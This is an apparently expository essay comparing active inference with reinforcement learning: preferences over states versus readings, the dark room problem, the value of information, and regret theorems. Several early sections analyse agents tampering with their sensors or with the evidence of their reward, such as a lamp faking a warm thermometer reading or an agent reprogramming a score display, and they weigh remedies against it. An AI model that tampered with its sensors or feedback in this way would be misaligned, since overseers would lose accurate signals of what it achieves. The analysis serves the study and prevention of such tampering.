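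Protecting P* does not stop the agent from using the lamp to get a warm reading. Everitt and colleagues' first answer to such input tampering is to score the whole history of actions and observations, so that a warm reading counts only if the agent never touched the lamp. They prove that such a reward function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the job, because the function can reward exactly that way of acting. They note that this is of little practical use, since a designer who knew the right behaviour could program it directly. Their second answer is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world.

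### Do preferences about the world remove the temptation?

The idea comes from *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), which proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model's hidden variables. In the room example, the model predicts that the lamp will produce a warm reading in a cold room, so using the lamp gets low utility.

Hibbard's main example is a world with three hidden yes-or-no variables that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a break at each step. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both of its observations. Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would lose track of the pattern and guess the third variable less accurately. Its preference therefore gives it a reason to keep its observations accurate. In a world without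 chance, an agent with an accurate model would have nothing left to learn, so it would no longer have that reason. It would have no reason to fake its observations either.

The proof covers only this example, and it assumes that the agent's model is right. Suppose the model in the room example has only two states, warm and cold, and treats the thermometer as 99% reliable whatever the agent does. The agent turns on the lamp in a room that it thinks has a 5% chance of being warm. One warm reading raises this to 84%, and a second raises it to 99.8%. The model can't represent a lamp that warms the thermometer but not the room, so the agent wrongly concludes that the lamp is an excellent heater. Its preference is supposed to be about the room, but "warm" in its model now means whatever makes the thermometer read warm.

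A better model can tell the two apart only if they sometimes lead to different observations. When the agent switches off the heater, the reading falls slowly, but when it switches off the lamp, the reading falls at once. A model can therefore predict readings better if it represents the room and the lamp separately. Everitt and colleagues rely on this in a version of their grid world where the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The agent can later clear its view, so keeping track of where the real diamonds are helps a model predict later observations. If the lamp were always on and there were no other evidence of the room's temperature, representing the room and the lamp separately would not improve the model's predictions.

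The designer also has to identify the right part of the model. Hibbard suggests describing the target in advance, in words or pictures for example, and having the agent match the description to something in the model it learns. The match may fail, or several parts of the model may fit. Retraining can also break a working match. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that represent the same belief, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If the second replaces the first and the reward function stays the same, the agent starts to pursue the opposite of its goal.

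Even with a perfect model, a preference about states may be about the wrong ones. A thermometer reading is also a fact about the world, so "the thermometer reads warm" describes a state. Everitt and Hutter show this with a utility function that equals the reward the agent observes, yet is defined over complete states, including the condition of the agent's sensors. An agent with this utility function tampers as readily as any reinforcement learner. Everitt and Hutter prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if utility depends only on the part of the state that excludes the tampering.

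A preference about hidden states removes the incentive to use the lamp if the model represents the lamp correctly and the designer can identify which part of the model represents the room. Both conditions are realistic in a simple model written by hand, but neither is easy to check in a large learned model. An agent with a bad model may fail in more ordinary ways first. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

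### Learning what to value

A designer who can't write the utility function might have the agent learn it. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, which is not what people want from them. He proposed agents that are uncertain about which utility function is correct. The designer specifies what counts as evidence, and the agent maximises expected utility, weighting each possible utility function by its probability given that evidence.

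But the agent may be able to tamper with the evidence. Everitt and Hutter show why it would do so when the evidence is a score from someone who knows the right utility function. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the occupants want the room warm or cool, and the display shows a score of 1 when they are satisfied and 0 when they aren't. If the agent sees a 1, it discards every utility function that gives the present state a 0. The remaining functions all give the state a 1, so its expected utility is 1. By the same reasoning, expected utility equals the observed score whatever that score is. An agent that learns in this way therefore has as much incentive to alter the display as a plain reward maximiser does.

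Everitt and Hutter's remedy for tampering compares two predictions of the score, one based on the agent's knowledge of how the world works, including displays, and the other on its beliefs about what people value. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions match. In a warm room, an agent that thinks warm and cool are equally likely to be the right temperature should, based on its beliefs about values, expect a score of 1 with probability one half. If it reprograms the display, it knows the score will be 1, so the predictions differ and the rule forbids the action. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule has no incentive to tamper, but only for a single action followed by a single reward. They also leave open how to make the two predictions match in ordinary situations without tampering.

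Learning raises the separate question of what happens when people provide poor evidence about what they want. Dewey's proposal moves the tampering problem from the reward to the evidence, and the agent still needs a model it can use to recognise when it has corrupted that evidence.

### Which preferences about readings match a preference about the room

A designer who specifies a preference over states of the room can always derive the matching preference over sensor readings. Deriving a preference over states from one over readings can fail because of the limit that Champion and colleagues found, which ruled out a 95% preference for green in the grid robot's case.

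Suppose the thermometer now reads correctly 80% of the time, in both warm and cold rooms. Let c be the preferred probability that the room is warm. The matching preference for a warm reading is

P*(reads warm) = 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

As c, the preferred probability that the room is warm, goes from 0 to 1, the resulting probability of a warm reading goes from 0.2 to 0.8. No preference about the room therefore corresponds to a preferred probability of 0.95 for a warm reading.

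In a two-state model, the preferred probability of a reading must lie between its probabilities in the two states. With more states and readings, the allowed preferences are the weighted averages of the distributions of readings that the states produce. A noisier sensor makes this set smaller. Every preference over readings is allowed only if each state always produces its own distinct reading, as in an MDP.

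The limit doesn't affect an agent that only scores sensor readings. Champion and colleagues conclude that preferences about states are safer in this respect, but that preferences about observations are often more practical.

The result is also relevant to tampering. The calculation above left out the lamp, which always makes the thermometer read warm. Adding a state for "lamp on" raises the upper limit on the probability of a warm reading from 0.8 to 1, so the preference for 95% warm readings now matches some preferences about states. But in all of them the lamp has a probability of at least 0.75 of being on, because even a permanently warm room gives warm readings only 80% of the time. A designer who asks for more warm readings than a warm room would produce is therefore also asking for the lamp to be on some of the time.

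Asking for exactly 80% warm readings only partly solves the problem. A permanently warm room then has zero risk, but the noisy thermometer adds an ambiguity of 0.50. The lamp has a risk of 0.22 and no ambiguity. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore still chooses the lamp, while one that minimises only the divergence from its preferred readings chooses the warm room.

Noise also weakens a preference when the designer translates it from states to readings. If the preferred probability of a warm room is 0.9, the matching probability of a warm reading is 0.74. A plan that leaves the room equally likely to be warm or cold has a risk of 0.51 over states but only 0.13 over readings. Champion and colleagues prove that the risk over states is never lower than the risk over observations when the preferences match in this way. They leave open whether the difference affects behaviour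 in practice. It could easily do so when the agent weighs its goal against something else, such as information.

### The dark room

The dark room objection to active inference describes a shortcut much like the delusion box. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) write that an agent could "hack" the aim of minimising prediction error by retreating to a place where nothing happens. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does the same by filling its sensors with something simple.

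*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply that a dark room soon surprises a creature that expects food and water. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human wouldn't expect to spend long in a dark room, "although a bat might".

Suppose an agent can sit in a dark room or in a lit room where it sees four scenes equally often. The table gives the divergence of each room's observations from each of two preferred distributions.

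| | Dark room | Lit room |
|---|---|---|
| Human: 0.04 on darkness, 0.24 on each lit scene | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| Bat: 0.96 on darkness, 0.01 on each lit scene | 0.04 | 3.22 |

The human leaves the dark room and the bat stays, although both minimise the same quantity and find the room equally predictable. The reply therefore answers the original objection, because an agent with a suitable preferred distribution does not prefer darkness in general.

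This defense of active inference succeeds only because the preference is built into the model, so anyone who uses it concedes that goals come from outside the principle.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark give an account of where preferred observations come from. They say that some predictions about the body's condition are innate and held with high precision, meaning that the agent gives them great weight. Others gain precision through habit, or through learning from parents and peers. The order of importance can change, as it does for a hunger striker. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarise this account as a bias towards optimism.

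These predictions must differ from ordinary forecasts. A prisoner who has spent a year in a dark cell should forecast more darkness with near certainty, but still wants to get out. If the preferred distribution were learned in the same way as a forecast, the prisoner would by now prefer the cell. Whatever keeps the prisoner "predicting" daylight despite the evidence has the same role that desire has in other theories.

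Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent minimising expected free energy over the long term will leave dark rooms out of curiosity. This works while there is something to learn outside, but an agent that already knows its surroundings thoroughly would need a preference to make it move. Curiosity also doesn't explain why the agent should go to the kitchen rather than the library, and Sun and Firestone object that dancing, riding rollercoasters and giving to charity are not all forms of useful exploration.

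Philosophers disagree about how much the concession weakens the theory. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that solutions to the dark-room problem within predictive theories of the brain are either empirically inadequate or too hard to compute. Klein thinks the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. *The Problems with Prediction* separates several concerns, including whether the theory has any empirical content when its claims are very general and whether anyone can specify the surroundings that a creature is supposed to seek. These two concerns are connected, because it would be circular to infer an expectation from the fact that people leave dark rooms and then use it to explain why they leave, just as it would be with a reward inferred from the same behaviour.

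The concession matters little to an engineer, because nobody expected a heating system to discover on its own that people like to be warm. The designer supplies the preferred distribution, as they would have supplied a reward. But a preference for lit scenes gets the agent out of the dark room only if leaving is the easiest way to see them. An agent that prefers the sight of a garden could stay in the dark room and put on a virtual reality headset. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality among their real examples of input tampering, because people use it partly to convince themselves that they are somewhere more interesting.

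## Where the drive to explore comes from and how it competes with the goal

An agent that minimises expected free energy explores because its score includes a term for information gain. Advocates of active inference count this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where designers often add an exploration bonus to the reward simply because it helps. They argue that in active inference, the same quantity makes an agent both pursue its preferences and explore. Testing this claim requires finding out where the information term comes from and what sets its size relative to the goal term.

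### Does minimising free energy make an agent curious?

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues extend variational free energy into the future as directly as they can. They keep its formula, make the agent's beliefs depend on the policy, and average over the observations the agent expects:

FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

They call this the free energy of the future, or FEF. (It is different from the free energy of the expected future.) Expected free energy has the same formula except that Q(s|π), the belief before the observation, replaces Q(s|o,π), the belief after it. The average difference between the logarithms of these two beliefs is the information gain, so

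EFE = FEF − information gain

They conclude that the drive to explore is built into expected free energy and doesn't follow from minimising free energy in the future (FEF). They also say that minimising the FEF discourages exploration, because the FEF can be written with information gain as a positive term. Ordinary free energy has a similar term, which stops an agent's beliefs from moving further than the evidence requires.

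The FEF, a score for which lower is better, can either discourage exploration or be indifferent to it, depending on where P̃ encodes the preference. In the earlier food example, actions A and B each yield food half the time, but only A reveals the hidden state, and the preferred probability of food is 0.9. The designer can attach this preference to the observations and leave the agent's beliefs about the underlying states unchanged, or put it in the sensor model, so that food has probability 0.9 in every state.

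| Preference attached to | Score | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | FEF | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| Observations | EFE | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| Sensor model | FEF | 1.897 | 1.204 |
| Sensor model | EFE | 1.204 | 1.204 |

Only one of the four combinations makes the agent curious. Wei identifies another choice that matters when an agent plans several steps ahead. Standard active inference treats the predicted states at different steps as independent. If the agent instead uses the full distribution over sequences of states, its score matches a known approximation in reinforcement learning. That approximation assumes the agent will see the true state after its next move, so the agent has no reason to gather information.

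Millidge and colleagues also examine attempts to derive expected free energy as a bound on how surprising the future will be under the agent's preferences. One derivation gets the right expression but averages over states and observations separately instead of jointly. The two averages agree if states and observations are independent, which makes the sensors useless, or if observations never change the agent's beliefs, which leaves nothing to learn. With accurate beliefs, expected free energy is in fact below the expected surprise, as it is for action A (0.511 against 1.204), and seeking more information widens the gap.

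One reply from proponents, given by Sajid and colleagues, is that they want to describe curious agents. This is a reasonable design decision, but a reinforcement learning researcher could defend an exploration bonus the same way.

Friston and his collaborators have a more ambitious reply. According to Wei, they derive expected free energy from the physics of systems that persist over time rather than from what a good decision-maker should do. The derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have equal entropy, and Wei says it is an open question whether real environments satisfy this. Taken literally, the assumption fails for the grid robot when it follows a fixed route, because its actions then have zero entropy while its noisy sensor readings do not. Millidge and colleagues add that deriving the formula from a system's steady state still leaves unexplained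 why an agent should minimise the physical quantity the derivation starts from.

In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) sorts exploration objectives into "evidence" and "divergence" types, which correspond to the maximisers and matchers described earlier. A divergence objective favours varied observations, but in the food example it made noise as attractive as information.

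Using an information term may still be justified. Millidge and colleagues accept that exploring may make an agent do worse at first and better later, which they note is the standard justification for exploration bonuses. They suspect that a principled account needs an agent that models several connected steps and its own learning. Decision theory already has such an account.

### What an observation is worth to a reward maximiser

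Suppose a robot has to leave a parcel at one of two doors. It receives a reward of 1 for the right door and 0 for the wrong one, and it never finds out which reward it received. Before choosing, it can read a label that points to the right door 90% of the time, but reading it reduces the reward by 0.05.

If the robot starts with even odds, delivering at once earns an average reward of 0.5, while reading the label first and following it earns 0.9. Reading the label therefore raises the average reward by 0.4, so the robot should read it even without a bonus for curiosity.

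This is a case of a general definition that Wei adapts from Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966. The value of an observation is the expected reward of choosing after seeing it minus the expected reward of choosing without it:

Σ P(o) maxₐ Σ b(s|o)R(s,a) − maxₐ Σ b(s)R(s,a)

Here b(s) is the current belief and b(s|o) is the belief after observing o. The value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. In a POMDP, the policy with the highest expected reward accounts for this value at every step. An agent following that policy looks before it acts whenever looking is expected to raise later reward by more than the reward it gives up by looking.

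The value of an observation can differ greatly from its information gain. Suppose the robot is already 95% sure of the first door. If the label points to the second door, the robot's confidence in the first falls to 68%, but it should still go there. The label has no value because no reading would change the robot's choice. Its information gain is still 0.08 nats, compared with 0.37 at even odds.

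### Wei's comparison of three planners

The drawback of planning over beliefs is the computation, because the agent has to consider how every possible observation would change its later plans. Wei asks how far an information bonus can make up for skipping this step. Three planners face the same POMDP and the same reward:

- The optimal planner allows for everything it might observe and how it would respond.
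- The open-loop planner predicts future states but plans as if it will never update its beliefs again.
- The expected free energy planner is also open-loop, but adds the information gain to its reward.

All three planners see their observations and update their beliefs as they act, but the open-loop planner doesn't account for this when it plans, so it has no reason to give up reward for an observation. The table gives each planner's score in the parcel example. In units of reward, the third planner's score is the expected reward plus 1/λ times the information gain, where λ is the precision.

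| Planner | Even odds: deliver | Even odds: read first | 95% sure: deliver | 95% sure: read first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Open-loop | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Expected free energy, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Expected free energy, λ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Expected free energy, λ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

At even odds, the open-loop planner wrongly skips the label. The bonus corrects this mistake at λ = 1 and λ = 2 but is too small at λ = 10. When the robot is 95% sure, the bonus at λ = 1 makes it read a label that can't affect its decision. The planner makes the right choice in both situations only if λ is between about 1.6 and 7.4. If the penalty for reading the label were 0.005, the range would be about 16 to 74. No single λ works for both penalties, whereas the optimal planner needs no such adjustment.

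Wei's theorem compares how much reward the two open-loop planners lose relative to the optimal one. It uses an upper limit on the value of an observation. An observation can raise reward only by changing beliefs, and the information gain limits how much beliefs change on average. For a single decision, the observation is worth at most Rₘₐₓ√(2IG), where Rₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward. For the parcel robot at even odds, this limit is 0.86 and the label is worth 0.4. When the robot is 95% sure, the limit is 0.40 and the label is worth nothing. A small information gain therefore guarantees a small value, but the value can also be small when the gain is large.

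Over an unlimited number of steps with discount factor γ, the open-loop planner's loss is at most

ε/(1−γ) + (C+1)γRₘₐₓ·IG/(1−γ)²

IG is now the average information gain per step under the optimal policy. ε measures how far the open-loop planner's choices are from optimal, and C is the largest ratio of how often either open-loop planner reaches a situation to how often the optimal planner does. For the expected free energy planner, the limit is lower by (C+1)·IG/(1−γ). This reduction is the theorem's evidence that information gain helps close the gap.

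The result depends on several assumptions:

- **A known world.** The agent knows how the world works and updates its beliefs exactly. This is standard in planning theory, but rules out agents that are still learning.
- **A strong enough preference.** On average, the reward an agent gains by using an observation must be at least as large as the fall in the information still available. Checking this requires knowing how the optimal policy behaves, so Wei suggests simply making the differences in reward large.
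- **Better choices than the open-loop planner's.** The planner with the bonus must be at least as close to the optimal planner, by one measure of its choices. Wei finds this reasonable, but it assumes part of what one would like to prove.
- **No detours.** C must be finite, so neither open-loop planner may reach a situation that the optimal planner never would. A robot that pays for a useless label breaks this condition.
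- **At least 2 nats of information at every step.** This is the most demanding assumption. Gaining 2 nats from an observation requires at least eight possible observations, and the hidden state must keep changing so that there is always more to learn. The grid robot's two-colour sensor can never provide more than 0.69 nats.

Wei makes the last assumption partly for mathematical convenience, because √(2IG) is no larger than IG when IG is at least 2. Wei also argues that many real problems are easier, because the agent soon learns the hidden state and the three planners then behave alike.

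Even when the assumptions hold, the limits can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, C = 1 and an information gain of 2 nats, the limit is 360 for the open-loop planner and 320 for the other, before adding the ε term to each, yet no policy can have a loss above 20 in this setting. The theorem also compares only upper limits on the two losses, so it doesn't prove that one loss is smaller than the other. It does help explain the bonus as a rough substitute for planning over future observations, and the parcel example shows that this substitute can work or fail.

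The bonus is therefore useful mainly because it saves computation, though Wei notes that calculating the information gain can itself be computationally demanding. Sophisticated inference already accounts for the value of observations because it plans over updated beliefs. If it also keeps the bonus, a robot that is 95% sure and uses λ = 1 will again seek the useless label.

Wei also points out that a reward maximiser generally does better the more certain it is, whereas information gain is largest when the agent is uncertain and disappears once it knows the answer. Active sensing, an alternative from reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for having little uncertainty left after an observation. Reading the label leaves 0.33 nats of uncertainty when the robot starts at even odds and 0.12 when it is already 95% sure. Active sensing therefore favours the second situation, while information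 gain favours the first. Wei suggests that an agent with the active sensing reward may be less easily distracted from its task.

### Precision sets the price of information

The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides one bit of information, or 0.693 nats. Suppose an agent can choose between learning that bit and receiving 0.5 more reward. Under expected free energy, the information is worth 0.693/λ in units of reward. The agent therefore takes the information at λ = 1, where it is worth 0.693, but takes the reward at λ = 2, where the information is worth only 0.347. The two options are equal at about λ = 1.39.

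The precision λ therefore sets the weight on exploration. A designer who writes down P* directly never chooses a λ, but the preferred probabilities still determine that weight. If two outcomes differ in reward by 0.5, λ = 1 gives them preferred probabilities of 62% and 38%, and λ = 2 gives 73% and 27%. An agent with the first pair gives up the better outcome for one bit of information, but an agent with the second doesn't. Each bit exactly offsets a twofold difference in preferred probability, because one bit has a value of ln 2.

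So active inference lacks an exploration parameter only in the sense that its formula doesn't show one. Expected free energy fixes the exchange rate between nats and log preferences at one, but the designer still decides how many nats a unit of reward is worth. A designer might choose 62% and 38% as a mild preference between two outcomes without realising that this also makes the agent curious. (The softmax temperature is a separate setting, which doesn't affect which option has the better score.)

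Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, make the weight explicit. They study an agent that chooses a series of experiments, hoping both to learn about the world and to get good results. It picks the experiment with the highest value of

β × information gain − expected regret

where regret is how far a result falls short of the best one, as estimated by the agent. They call β the curiosity coefficient, and it corresponds to 1/λ. Their guarantees require β to be at least the lowest ratio of expected regret to information gain among the available experiments. In other words, at least one experiment must offer information worth its cost. If the most favourable one has an expected regret of 0.5 and yields one bit, β must be at least 0.72, which means a λ of at most 1.39.

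When this and some other conditions hold, the agent's beliefs converge on the truth. The number of experiments that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to β, so too much curiosity weakens the guarantee. Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses, and the wrong ones predict results that are worse by at least 0.1 on average. The expected probability on wrong hypotheses is then guaranteed to fall to 5% after about 280 experiments if β = 1, or about 550 if β = 2. If every result is equally good, the formula gives no finite number, because it relies on differences in regret to distinguish the hypotheses.

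The minimum β can also rise as the agent learns. If even the most favourable experiment has an expected regret of 0.1 and yields only 0.001 nats of information, β must be at least 100. Li and colleagues therefore suggest raising β when the agent is very uncertain or when little information is available. They also give an upper bound on total regret, but it includes the agent's error in estimating regret at each step. If that error never shrinks, the bound grows in proportion to the number of experiments, however curious the agent is.

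### When the agent has to learn how the world works

Wei's agents know how their actions affect the world. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies agents that have to learn this over many episodes. An agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything from the start. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, the average loss per episode stays constant, but if it grows like √K, that average falls towards zero.

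One comparison tests versions of active inference and control as inference against two reinforcement learning algorithms, UCBVI and Bayes-UCBVI. Both algorithms are deliberately optimistic. They add a bonus to each action's estimated value, large enough to offset any underestimate that bad luck is likely to have caused. To make the comparison fair, the active inference agents have the same beliefs as Bayes-UCBVI, and the versions that always take the best-scoring action differ from it only in the bonus. The information considered here is about the effects of actions, which active inference calls novelty.

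A novelty bonus shrinks faster than the estimation errors it is meant to correct. After n tries of an action, the typical error in its estimated value is proportional to 1/√n, but the bonus is proportional to 1/n. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.1 and the bonus is 0.01 after 100 tries. After 10,000 tries, they are 0.01 and 0.0001. An agent that has had bad luck with the best action may therefore underestimate its value by more than the bonus can correct, stop trying it, and never discover the mistake. Multiplying the bonus by a constant w only postpones the problem until n is about w².

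Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent with a fixed weight on novelty can fail even in a problem with four states and two actions. With probability at least 1/24, it chooses the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs, and its regret grows in proportion to K. Agents that choose by softmax keep trying every action, but at a fixed temperature they also keep making mistakes, so their regret grows in proportion to K too.

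A designer relying on novelty would generally have to shrink λ at least as fast as 1/√K to bring regret down to the order of √K. For a million episodes, λ would have to be of the order of 0.001. But Da Costa and colleagues showed that an agent that already knows the world maximises reward when λ is large. A single fixed precision λ therefore can't make an agent both learn reliably and then exploit what it knows.

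The paper fixes this by using the square root of novelty, which shrinks at the right rate, and multiplying it by the range of rewards the agent can still get. This agent, called "calibrated" active inference, has regret of order √K. Its guarantee is still weaker than Bayes-UCBVI's by a factor of √Γ, where Γ is the largest number of states a single action can lead to. If Γ is 100, the guaranteed regret is ten times as large. Both guarantees are upper limits, so calibrated active inference might do as well in practice, but for a fixed reward the theory gives no reason to prefer it.

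Information does have an advantage when the goal keeps changing in response to what the agent has seen. An adversary who sees the agent's data can choose the goal for which the agent's estimates are most wrong. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus protects against errors that matter for one particular reward function, and its regret here can grow almost in proportion to K. A novelty bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so it covers every goal at once and keeps regret of order √K. Kandemir and Çelikok acknowledge that an older reinforcement learning method, which bounds the error in the whole transition distribution, offers similar protection.

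This protection comes with higher regret than the best possible agent would have. In the problems they analyse, changing goals multiply the regret of an agent like calibrated active inference by about √S, where S is the number of states, but multiply the best possible agent's regret by only about the fourth root of S. For 10,000 states, these factors are 100 and 10. The best agent does better because it treats past goals as clues about the world, since whoever chose them may have known how the world works. Active inference can't do this because it takes its preferences as given.

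These results are all worst-case theorems, and the main text reports no experiments. They show that novelty fails on some simple problems, but not how often it fails in practice.

The paper also shows that an agent can be curious about things that don't matter. When the agent sees the state directly, the information gain about the state equals the entropy of the next state, so an action with random results always counts as informative. Suppose a robot can do its job or watch a screen that shows one of 1,000 pictures at random. Each picture yields 6.9 nats, so if the job gives 0.5 more reward, the robot prefers the screen at any λ below about 13.8, even if it already knows the exact probability of every picture. A reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs would ignore the screen, because no picture would change what it does next.

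## Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and positive only when the agent reaches the goal. It can describe the goal perfectly and still give the agent nothing to learn from. Suppose a robot has to choose correctly between two doors 20 times in a row, and it receives a reward of 1 if it gets all 20 right and 0 otherwise. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until then it can't tell better policies from worse ones.

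A preferred distribution with nearly all its probability on the goal has the same problem, because every plan the agent knows about leads to outcomes it hardly prefers. In either framework, the designer can give the agent a reason to explore. The designer can also use shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards or preferred outcomes that lead towards the goal.

### Four control tasks from 2020

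Tschantz and colleagues tested their agent, which minimises the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), on four simulated tasks with different kinds of reward.

| Task | Reward | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive an underpowered car up a hill | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | An agent without the information term, and one with a different exploration bonus | Solved in a single trial, while the others failed on average |
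| Cup Catch: move a cup to catch a ball attached to it | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | The same two agents | No advantage |
| Half Cheetah: make a two-legged body run or flip | Speed minus a penalty for effort, at every step | SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no model of the world | Higher reward |
| Ant Maze: move a four-legged body around a maze | None | Random actions | Covered more of the maze |

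The agent predicted the effects of its actions with an ensemble of neural networks, each trained on different batches of the data. It counted a plan as informative if the networks predicted different outcomes for it. Another network predicted the reward. Each run began with one episode of random actions, and the agent retrained its networks from scratch before every new episode.

The Mountain Car result shows why the information term matters when rewards are sparse. Until the car reaches the goal, the agent has seen only rewards of 0, so its reward network should predict 0 everywhere. Every plan then scores equally badly on the goal term, and an agent without the information term has no basis for choosing between them. Over 20 episodes, that agent stayed in the region that random actions can reach, while the full agent visited almost every combination of position and speed. The other comparison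 agent also failed, but the reason is less clear, since it sought out states where its model's predictions had high variance.

In their 2009 mountain car experiment, Friston and colleagues had in effect built the route into the training valley, whereas the 2020 agent found the route itself. Its success came from the information term rather than the preferred distribution, which the agent that failed also had.

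In Cup Catch, all the agents reached about the same performance after roughly 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random actions catch the ball often enough to make directed exploration unnecessary. A sparse reward is therefore a problem only if the agent is unlikely to find it by chance.

The Half Cheetah comparison is harder to interpret. In the full paper, the SAC result is its performance after 100 episodes, but in a workshop version by Tschantz and colleagues, it is the performance after 2,000. Matching SAC's 2,000-episode performance in 100 episodes would be far more impressive than beating it after the same number of episodes. Either way, as the paper notes, agents that learn a model of the world usually need less experience than agents that don't. The paper reports no comparison on this task with an agent that has the same model but lacks the information term.

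The Ant Maze result shows only that the agent explores better than chance, since the comparison agent acted at random. The results are averages over five runs, or four for Ant Maze. They were early evidence that active inference could work beyond toy problems, but they provide little evidence of how it compares with the reinforcement learning methods of 2026.

### A preferred distribution over the reward itself

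The experiments by Tschantz and colleagues don't test their claim that their approach is a more flexible way to think about reward. In the three tasks with a goal, the environment computed a reward and the agent received it as an observation. The preferred distribution was a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on the highest reward available in the task. Somebody still had to write the reward function and know its maximum.

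The agent's prediction of the reward in each state was another bell curve with a variance of 1. The KL divergence between two such curves depends only on the distance between their centres:

KL = (r_max − m)²/2

Here m is the predicted reward and r_max is the maximum reward, so the goal term is half the squared difference between them, averaged over the states the agent expects to visit.

If the maximum reward is 1, a sure reward of 0.5 carries a penalty of 0.5²/2 = 0.125. A coin toss between a state with reward 0 and a state with reward 1 carries a penalty of 0.5 or 0 respectively, which averages 0.25. The agent therefore prefers the sure reward, whereas a reward maximiser is indifferent. In earlier examples, minimising a divergence made agents favour gambles. Here the prediction for a single state is already as wide as the preferred distribution, so a gamble mainly adds the risk of a large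 shortfall.

In the sparse tasks this difference disappears. If the agent predicts a reward of exactly 0 or 1 in every state, the goal term is half the probability of missing the reward, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected reward with a precision λ of ½. In Mountain Car, where the agent did best against its rivals, the preferred distribution was therefore equivalent to an ordinary reward. The low precision also makes the agent very curious, because a reward of 1 is worth only 0.5 nats, while one bit of information is worth 0.69.

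With the denser rewards of Half Cheetah, squaring the shortfall does matter. If the maximum is 1, raising the reward from 0 to 0.1 reduces the cost by 0.095, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by only 0.005. The agent therefore has the most to gain from improving its lowest rewards. The designer also has to choose the centre carefully, because running speed has no obvious maximum. With the centre at 10, a reward of 12 would have the same cost as a reward of 8.

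Tschantz and colleagues suggest that preferred distributions could be useful for goals where more is not always better. For example, an agent that should drive at 10 metres per second can go too fast as well as too slow. But a reward equal to minus the squared error in speed would express the same goal. Tschantz and colleagues leave other preferred distributions to future work.

### Intermediate goals on a nine-tile grid

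Torresan and colleagues studied preferred distributions that don't depend on a reward from the environment. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each move would take them. Each episode had five steps, including the starting position, so an agent could make four moves. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six reach the goal.

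The experiment compared four kinds of preferred distribution, using hard and soft goals, each with and without shaping. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on the target tile, while a soft goal spread it out, with less for tiles further from the target. Without shaping, the target was the final corner at every step. With shaping, each step had its own target tile, and these targets traced a route to the corner.

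| | Soft goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| With shaping | Nearly all succeeded after about 17 episodes, with some later lapses | All succeeded in every episode from the 8th on |
| Without shaping | Slower, with a sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes | Much the same, with a smaller drop |

Each cell covers ten agents over 200 episodes. Without shaping, soft-goal agents spent 15% of their time on the goal tile and hard-goal agents spent 14.2%. An agent can be on that tile in at most one of the five steps, so the two groups succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, this is weak evidence that soft goals are better.

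The shaped agents did better because the designer had given them more information, by working out a route and writing it into their preferences. But they learned less about how the grid works. They settled on that one route and had little reason to try others, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

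Soft goals worked less well than hard ones when combined with shaping. Moves in this grid are deterministic, so an agent that knows its route predicts a single tile at each step. That prediction can't match a preference spread over several tiles. The soft-goal agents therefore gave similar scores to plans that reached the goal and plans that didn't.

### Why an unfamiliar plan can beat a good one

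Without shaping, some plans that missed the goal scored better than plans that reached it, because the divergence favours uncertain predictions. In the earlier example, where the preferred distribution gave the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each other tile 0.01, a familiar four-move route to the goal had a total risk of 13.9. An unfamiliar plan that could lead to any tile had a lower, and therefore better, risk of 7.6.

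If the agent instead scores the plans by expected log preference alone, the familiar route scores −13.9 and the unfamiliar plan −16.4, so the order reverses. The unfamiliar plan's predictions have an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2, at each step. When the score includes entropy, this adds 8.8 over four steps, far more than the plan's disadvantage of 2.5.

Torresan and colleagues point out that this mistake usefully makes agents try neglected plans and learn where they lead, after which the agents no longer favor those plans. The variational free energy of each plan, another part of the agent's calculation, also counts against plans with uncertain results, but not always enough to correct the order.

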